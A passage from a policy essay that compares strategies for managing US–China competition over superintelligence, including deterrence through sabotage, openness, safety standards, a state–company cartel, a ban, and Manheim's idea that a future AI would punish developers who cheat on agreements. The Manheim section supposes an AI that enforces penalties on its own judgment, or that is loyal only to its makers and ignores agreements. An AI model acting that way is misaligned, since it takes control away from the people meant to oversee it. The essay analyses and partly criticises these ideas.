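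Mazarr concedes that a single profound threshold could change this. His strategy is therefore most convincing in a world where few states would want to sabotage a rival anyway. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before. Progress could still be gradual at that rate, but there would be less time between steps. A government would also find a promise not to attack hardest to keep when it mattered most, once it believed that its rival was about to take a decisive lead.

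### Would a faster race be safer?

Kreps blames uncertainty more than power. She starts from the security dilemma described by the political scientist Robert Jervis. When a state arms to protect itself, its rivals cannot tell whether the weapons are for defence or attack, so they assume the worst and arm too. She points to the early nuclear age, when Washington and Moscow understood each other poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI makes the dilemma worse because outsiders cannot count AI capabilities the way they can count missiles.

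Kreps would therefore shorten the uncertain period before AGI by moving faster, as long as governments could follow each other's progress through published test results, disclosures about models and estimates of computing power. She also expects AGI to make crises easier to manage. It might forecast the economic effects of sanctions or the risk that a blockade would escalate. If rival governments ran separate simulations with some shared assumptions, they might at least agree on where a dangerous policy would lead.

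In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that the race is dangerous because of its speed, and that companies under competitive pressure cut corners. By 2025 they were giving outside testers days or weeks to examine models that they might have held back for months two years earlier. The published safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did.

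Brundage extends the argument to war. Automated military systems might react to one another so quickly that fighting starts before anyone understands why, much as trading programs reacted to one another in the 2010 stock market "flash crash." A government might also attack because it fears losing its nuclear deterrent. The superpowers had years to develop doctrines and hotlines for nuclear weapons, but the balance in AI can shift within weeks. A faster race would give Kreps's observers less time to understand what they see.

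Much of this disagreement depends on timing. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If the uncertain period carried a 3% chance of war each year, the total risk would be about 46% over 20 years and 14% over five. But if racing raised the yearly risk to about 11.5%, the five-year period would be no safer than the 20-year one. If Brundage is right, there is no long uncertain period to shorten.

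Kreps's case for openness is stronger than her case for speed. Governments could publish test results and computing estimates however fast AI development moves, and a fierce race gives companies more reason to hide their progress. Half of the AI researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view already expected companies to keep research-accelerating models to themselves. Openness also calms a rival only if the information disclosed is reassuring. Kreps attributes the fear of AGI mainly to ambiguity, so she offers little to a government that clearly sees a monopoly coming well in advance.

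Brundage proposes instead that governments agree on minimum safety standards, check compliance, and reward or penalise one another accordingly. The standards would cover human oversight, safeguards against helping people make biological or chemical weapons, and the security of the most capable systems. He suggests that the United States and China might even want each other's leading AI projects to be well defended, just as each would rather the other kept its nuclear weapons secure. This directly conflicts with MAIM, which depends on those projects staying vulnerable. The weakness of his proposal is that cooperation would have to advance faster than the technology.

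### A cartel of states and companies

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that governments could limit AI through an ordinary arms treaty. They say AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and are mixed together throughout the economy. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft, but one checking what an AI model is for might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the owner uses it. States would rather compete than allow inspections that could expose both military weaknesses and trade secrets.

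One proposal is to make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. Long-range missiles and space rockets once looked much the same, but by the 1970s the superpowers had put their missiles in hardened underground silos and kept their space rockets above ground. Armed forces could create similar differences in AI by using special chips, separate networks, digital watermarks, or systems whose decisions people can audit.

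A small group of leading states and companies would set these rules. Vaynman and Volpe think one country could not do this alone, since American chip controls did not stop DeepSeek. They think even a deal between the United States and China would leave out too many capable developers. Members would audit one another and supply military AI only to countries that followed the rules, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group attaches conditions to nuclear exports. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid being shut out of markets. American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion could have cost them $600 million a year.

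In a footnote, Vaynman and Volpe say that the cartel can work only if reaching AGI first does not give a state a massive advantage that it could use to eliminate its adversaries. Cheating must also bring only a small and short-lived gain. They therefore assume that no state can gain an intolerable monopoly, and don't offer a way to live with one.

The cartel would also do little to restrain AI research. A company could build a superintelligence in a civilian laboratory without breaking any rule about marking military systems. A rival government might know which drones were autonomous and still fear what the laboratory would invent.

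### Banning superintelligence

States could agree to ban superintelligence so that no rival has it. Andrea Miotti, writing in Persuasion, wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then negotiate a verified agreement with other countries. He thinks governments could monitor it because advanced AI depends on a few suppliers and on datacentres that use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one such datacentre in the United Arab Emirates. But Miotti warns that better algorithms and chips could make such projects too small to monitor, perhaps within a few years.

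Miotti comes close to reading A, the rejection of every monopoly including one's own, but only by assuming that nobody could control a superintelligence. The main weakness of a ban is that a government that trusted its own engineers to control one would have a reason to sign, let its rivals comply, and continue in secret. Even states with a shared interest in restraint might still fail to restrain themselves, as the mutual sabotage in Root's game suggests.

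David Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes an unusual way to deter cheating. Governments, companies and the public would endorse the principle that anyone who breaks an agreement on superintelligence should lose more than they gain by doing so, and the future superintelligence would enforce it. If the system shared broadly human values, it would understand treachery and might refuse to reward makers who had cheated, or might punish them. The principle would be so widely known by then that developers would struggle to keep it out of the system's training data.

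The penalty has to exceed the gain from cheating because enforcement is uncertain. Suppose cheating is worth 100 to the builder. A penalty of 100 deters the builder only if it is sure that the AI will impose the penalty. A penalty of 150 deters the builder if it thinks enforcement is more than two-thirds likely, and a penalty of 500 does so if it thinks enforcement is more than 20% likely.

Manheim admits that a system loyal only to its makers might ignore the agreement. He replies that such a system would be untrustworthy, so building it would be disastrous for the makers too. That reply seems too quick, because a government might find an AI that obeys it and disregards everyone else's rules very trustworthy. Its rivals have most reason to fear such an AI. A builder might also convince itself that it was acting in self-defence and that a fair-minded AI would agree. Manheim claims only that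 his proposal would shift incentives "at least marginally", which is reasonable. The proposal requires little, but it can only supplement other agreements.

The plan tries to make a monopoly worthless to anybody who obtains it by cheating. It also does little to settle whether a monopoly is intolerable. Because the AI would decide whom to punish, the plan may not reassure a government that worries mainly about losing control.

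### Does an agreement need force behind it?

Hendrycks and his co-authors reject a moratorium that lacks enforcement. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to agree to a halt only if they can detect and stop cheating. Miotti would enforce a ban through export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation.

Sanctions work poorly against a state that expects to win, since a country with the only superintelligence might be able to ignore them. Cutting off chips is more useful because it makes winning less likely. Suppose a state that cheats has a 30% chance of gaining something it values at 100, and expects to lose 20 from sanctions. Cheating is still worth 10 on average. If a chip embargo also halves its chance of success, cheating is worth −5.

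An embargo might therefore be enough against most countries, which have to import advanced chips. It would be much weaker against the United States, whose companies design most of these chips, or against China if its own chip industry catches up. Either might already own enough chips for a secret project. These two countries are also the most likely to break the ban, so the argument for keeping force in reserve applies most strongly to them, even though using force against them would be the most dangerous.

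A threat of force would matter less if both governments believed Miotti's premise. Neither would then want to build a superintelligence, and each would mainly need to know that the other was not building one. But neither can be sure what the other believes, and a ban would have to work better than nuclear nonproliferation has. North Korea built a bomb despite the nonproliferation regime, and the world has lived with it. If superintelligence is as dangerous as the ban's supporters think, one successful violation could be fatal.

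Brundage would allow a coalition of compliant states to threaten military action as a last resort, for example if a country removed human oversight from high-risk AI research. He distinguishes this from a preventive attack because the rules and the violation would be clear beforehand. Clear rules would reduce mistakes and might bring the coalition more support, but the violator's nuclear weapons would be just as dangerous.

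Manheim's principle needs no military threat because the punishment comes from the AI, but only after someone has built it. To prevent that, governments would still need inspections, chip controls or, in the end, force. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, is therefore right that an agreement needs a way to stop a determined cheat before it succeeds. But it does not show that governments must start by threatening sabotage, and the threat could make an agreement harder to reach if it convinced each side that the other was preparing to attack.

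The table groups the strategies by how they deal with the fear of a rival's monopoly. Protection and retaliation need a separate category because they only discourage a frightened state from acting on that fear.

| What happens to the fear | Strategy | How |
|---|---|---|
| Uses it | MAIM | A frightened rival's threat of sabotage restrains the builder |
| Leaves it in place | Mueller's protection | An attack looks likely to fail |
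| Leaves it in place | Mueller's threat of retaliation | An attack looks too costly |
| Reduces it | Mueller's reassurance | The rival expects better treatment |
| Reduces it | AGI Rideout | Coming second becomes survivable |
| Reduces it | Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium | Promises, awareness and resilience make a sudden defeat look unlikely |
| Reduces it | Kreps's faster, more open race | States spend less time guessing |
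| Reduces it | Brundage's verified standards | States have less reason to expect recklessness |
| Reduces it | Vaynman and Volpe's cartel | Military AI becomes easier to recognise |
| Removes its cause | International ban | Nobody builds a superintelligence, as long as the ban holds |
| Removes its cause | Manheim's principle | A cheat gains nothing, if the AI enforces the agreement |
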